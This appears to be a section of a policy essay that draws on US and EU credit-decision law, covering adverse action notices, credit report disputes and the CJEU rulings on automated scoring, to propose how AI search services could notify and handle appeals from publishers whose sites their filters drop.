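The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under ECOA. It requires lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse someone credit. The FCRA requires a simpler notice when they offer someone worse terms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025), the adverse action notice must state what the lender did, name its main regulator, and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Under CFPB rules, an applicant who has to ask for the reasons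 has 60 days to do so, and the lender has 30 days to reply.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules for credit denials, says a bank must disclose its principal reasons for turning down an applicant, though more than four are unlikely to help her. If the bank used a credit scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, even if the applicant can't see why a factor such as "age of automobile" would predict repayment. If the application passed one stage and failed the next, the reasons must come from the stage it failed. The bank doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived there long enough.

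The commentary also suggests how to pick the reasons from a score. For each factor $j$, the bank takes the average points $\bar{s}_j$ of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and subtracts her own points $s_j$:

$$d_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

The bank gives the factors with the biggest gaps as its reasons. It may measure the gaps against the average of all applicants instead. The example below applies the same method to an invented score for the nurse's site, with a pass mark of 50.

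| Factor | Her site | Sites just above the pass mark | Gap | All sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain's history | 5 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Links from other sites | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Copied text | 12 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Page layout | 9 | 8 | −1 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 53 | 21 | 63 | 31 |

The first comparison puts the casino's history on her domain far ahead, and the second puts links slightly ahead of it. If a service used the second comparison and gave only the top reason, she could spend months asking people to link to her without being told about the casino's history, a problem she could disprove in a minute.

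If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the U.S. Code requires the bank to tell the Ohio woman so, give her the score it used, and name the credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, that supplied the report. The bank must also tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute its contents. The closest thing in credit to a demotion is being accepted on much worse terms than most borrowers, and in that case the lender only has to tell the borrower that a report affected the terms.

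If a borrower's credit report lists a debt that isn't hers and she disputes it, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the bureau 30 days to investigate for free, and up to 15 more if she sends new information. The bureau must send the dispute to the item's supplier within five business days. It must correct or delete any item that is wrong or incomplete, or that it can't verify, and it can't restore a deleted item unless the supplier certifies that it is accurate. If she asks, the bureau must also notify lenders who received the old version in the past six months. If she loses, she can add a short statement of her side to the file. A bureau may drop a dispute as frivolous, but it has to tell her why.

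### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Some lenders use models so complex that the lenders can't tell which factors decided a case. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that these lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, so a lender that can't give such reasons may not use the model. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency's new leadership withdrew the circular and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the agency won't enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

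The circular only interpreted the law, so its withdrawal left the underlying requirements in place. Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons when they deny credit, and its commentary still requires them to disclose the factors they actually scored. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A lender with an opaque model now faces less risk of action by its federal regulator, but about the same risk of a lawsuit from a determined plaintiff.

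A bigger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB finalized three amendments to Regulation B, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). They took effect on 21 July, and none concerns adverse action notices. The most important ends the regulation's recognition of disparate impact, the principle that a lender can be liable for a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. NCLC traces the deleted passage to 1977. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders that applicants may still try to bring such claims in court under ECOA itself.

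American regulators have kept refusal letters but given up much of the power to check for patterns across refusals. This matters to publishers because the owner of a dialect site who has lost two pages can't tell bias from bad luck, and neither can a borrower with one refusal letter. Disparate impact claims allowed someone to look at the whole pattern of refusals, much as Douek's audits would.

### How well disputes work

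The best measurement of errors in credit reports is an old one, a 2012 FTC study of 1,001 people chosen to match the public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them check 2,968 reports from the three main bureaus for possible errors and encouraged them to dispute any that could affect their credit standing. The company behind the FICO score then rescored the reports.

In a study of 1,001 people, one in four found an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got at least one error corrected. Of those who filed disputes, four in five saw some change to their report. About 5% had errors serious enough to make a loan or insurance more expensive, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Slides in the Utah Legislature's files use the same study to call 97.8% of credit reports materially accurate. The 5% and 97.8% figures can both be right,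 because most people have three reports and one bad report is enough to spoil a mortgage application.

The study identified errors mostly from the bureaus' corrections. It could miss real errors that a bureau refused to fix, and count accurate items as errors when a bureau deleted them because nobody could verify them. The participants also had help that ordinary borrowers don't get. The results are therefore good evidence that the procedure works for people who have patient help, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

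Newer figures come mostly from complaints to the CFPB. It received about 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 88% of those it forwarded to companies, people said they had already tried to settle the matter with the company. Companies closed 40% with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, and 51% with only an explanation.

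How often people get relief seems to depend on how closely regulators oversee the credit bureaus. The three main bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints from people who had already disputed an error in 2019, but in less than 2% in 2021, according to the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional. The CFPB criticised them publicly in 2022 and the rates recovered. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, while the new administration was cutting back the CFPB. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had agreed to a legally binding order on its dispute process days before the change of government, showed no similar fall.

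Experian's drop is suggestive, but some of it may be relabelling, because the CFPB has since reported that the bureaus used different definitions of relief. By the agency's count, the three bureaus together closed more complaints with relief in 2025 (2.1 million) than in 2024 (1.3 million). Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints and blames credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge bad entries, including accurate ones.

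Credit bureaus' replies to complaints are often poor. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times each, and that average response times exceeded 50 days in the most recent months. Consumers and bureaus also often disagree about whether a dispute took place. About 90% of the people complaining said they had already disputed the problem, but Equifax confirmed this in around 37% of cases and TransUnion in around 30%. An appeals process for publishers should therefore at least issue a receipt for each appeal.

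In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers to answer disputes covering 38 million items, ProPublica reports. If they had checked every item by hand, they would have had about 32 seconds for each:

$$\frac{171 \times 2{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600}{38{,}000{,}000} \approx 32 \text{ seconds}$$

Credit disputes can take much longer than the 15 minutes that the earlier estimates allowed for website appeals. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan from her credit reports. She sent the bureaus a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe it. TransUnion answered her fourth attempt with a postcard saying it didn't believe she had sent the dispute. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

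Credit reporting also shows how fast complaints can multiply. The CFPB received just over 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and about 5.8 million in 2025, roughly 38 times as many. It attributes the rise partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file on people's behalf. If appeals from websites grew by the same factor, the 40,200 in the earlier example would become about 1.5 million, or a year's work for about 190 people. The problem might well be worse for websites, because a spammer, unlike a borrower with only one identity, can buy another domain for a few dollars.

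### The European version

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits fully automated decisions that use personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The National Law Review lists consent and necessity for a contract among the exceptions. If a company relies on either of these, the person still has the right to give their side and contest the decision.

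In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a credit score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculates scores and that lenders decide. The court disagreed. Michalsons, a law firm, quotes the test: a score is a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score nearly always led to refusal, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 fall on the bureau and not just on the lender.

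In the United States, the letter to the Ohio woman has to state that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it, so the lender gives reasons and the bureau corrects records. In Europe, whoever produces an influential score is also accountable for it. The European approach would suit websites better. If a search company skips every site with a bad Google spam score, its staff may not know why Google marked the nurse's site down.

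In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information showing that her credit was very good. According to the CJEU, a court-appointed expert thought she needed the formula, her value on each factor and a list of other people's scores to check the explanation. The company replied that its method was a trade secret.

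In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit scoring company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person scored can understand which of her data it used and how, according to Mondaq's summary. The company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If it claims trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine them in private, according to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Private examination might suit search companies, whose best argument against giving full reasons is that spammers would read them too.

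In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 and repealing the P2B regulation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions would no longer be prohibited by default. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft by the member states dropped the change to Article 22. Parliament hasn't agreed to the package, so Article 22 is unchanged.

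The midwife in Galway would probably fail with a GDPR claim. The GDPR protects people, and a rating of a blog is at best arguably information about the blogger. She would also have to show that losing readers of a hobby blog affects her about as much as a refusal of credit. The SCHUFA test also refers to a contract with the person, and she has none with an AI search service.

### How far the comparison goes

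Credit law lets a borrower dispute the facts in her file but not the score based on them, even if a careful person would have scored her higher. Under the same rule, the nurse could contest a gambling label but not a quality classifier's score, which is a judgement based only on her text.

The method for picking reasons has a similar limit. It works for a score that adds up separate factors, as Google's main scores do, according to its engineer. A classifier that turns a whole page into one number has no factors to compare. The service could rerun the decision with one change, such as hiding the site's name, and see whether the outcome differs. This would yield a real reason only if someone had guessed correctly what to change.

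Credit-denial notices do show that a duty to explain needn't rest on privacy, because businesses get them too. A lender must notify a business with revenue of $1 million or less within 30 days, though it may do so by phone, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants* explains. For a larger business, the lender only has to give notice within a reasonable time. A rule for websites could likewise give small publishers the fuller notice, whereas EU media law gives the most protection to media companies. However, only consumers have the FCRA's right to dispute a record. A refused business learns the reason from the lender, but the FCRA doesn't help it correct its file, and the nurse most needs a correction.

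The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) also exists to prevent discrimination, which is harder to hide when lenders must write down their reasons. Most publishers can argue for notice only on the ground that it improves accuracy.

A credit application includes the applicant's name and address, and the lender's 30 days to give notice run from the day the application is complete. Under the commentary, the lender's duty to notify ends if someone who applied by phone won't give an address. An AI search service could reasonably adopt that rule and notify owners who register.

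Publishers don't apply to pass a training filter, so the closest parallel in credit is lenders' searches of credit bureau files for people to send offers to. Under the U.S. Code, a lender must tell the people who receive offers that it used their reports, but it doesn't have to notify the people it passed over. It must also keep its selection criteria on file for three years. Congress thus dealt with mass selection by requiring records, and a developer could do the same by keeping each version of its blocklists, rules and cutoffs for auditors to inspect.

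Credit law fits blocklists best. The person who added the nurse's platform years ago may have left no explanation, and under the FCRA's rule the maintainer would have to delete an entry it can't verify. The duty to notify past recipients would help with lists that many developers have copied, provided the maintainer knows who those developers are. The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* requires a bureau that reports arrests, tax liens or similar public records to employers either to tell the person at the time or to follow strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date. A list maintainer with no way to reach site owners could follow the second approach.

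### A notice for a dropped site

American regulators publish sample letters that lenders can copy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 202* contains ten, including two for business credit. A similar form for a site that a company has dropped from its AI search index might look like the one below, in which the company, the list and the figures are invented.

A notice modeled on credit scoring law would tell a publisher when software removed its site from an AI search index, that no person reviewed the decision, and that the search company's answers will not use or link to its pages until the site is restored. It would give the main reasons in specific terms, for example that a licensed list has described the domain as a gambling site since 14 May 2019 and that 312 of the 340 sites linking to it are gambling sites. It would also name the list's supplier, explain that the supplier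 did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and say that the publisher can ask the supplier to correct the label. The publisher would have 60 days to request a free copy of the records behind these reasons. It could dispute any record by replying to the notice, saying what is wrong and, if it recently acquired the domain, when it did so. The search company would send a receipt, and a person would answer within 30 days. If the company could not verify a record, it would delete it, reassess the site without it, and tell any company it had sent the record to in the past six months. The publisher could not use this process to dispute the order of results or the search company's view of its writing, and answers might still not link to a restored site.

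The nurse could reply with the two sentences about buying the domain, and a reviewer could check them against the domain's registration records. The notice leaves out the score, the weights and the cutoff. A real casino would learn that its links got it flagged, but site owners already learn this from Google's notices about "unnatural links".

If the first reason had been "quality of your text", the form would be just as complete, and judging by the standard of "length of residence", it might even satisfy an American bank regulator. But she would have no record to request and nothing to dispute, so she could only guess at how to rewrite sixty pages or leave them as they are.
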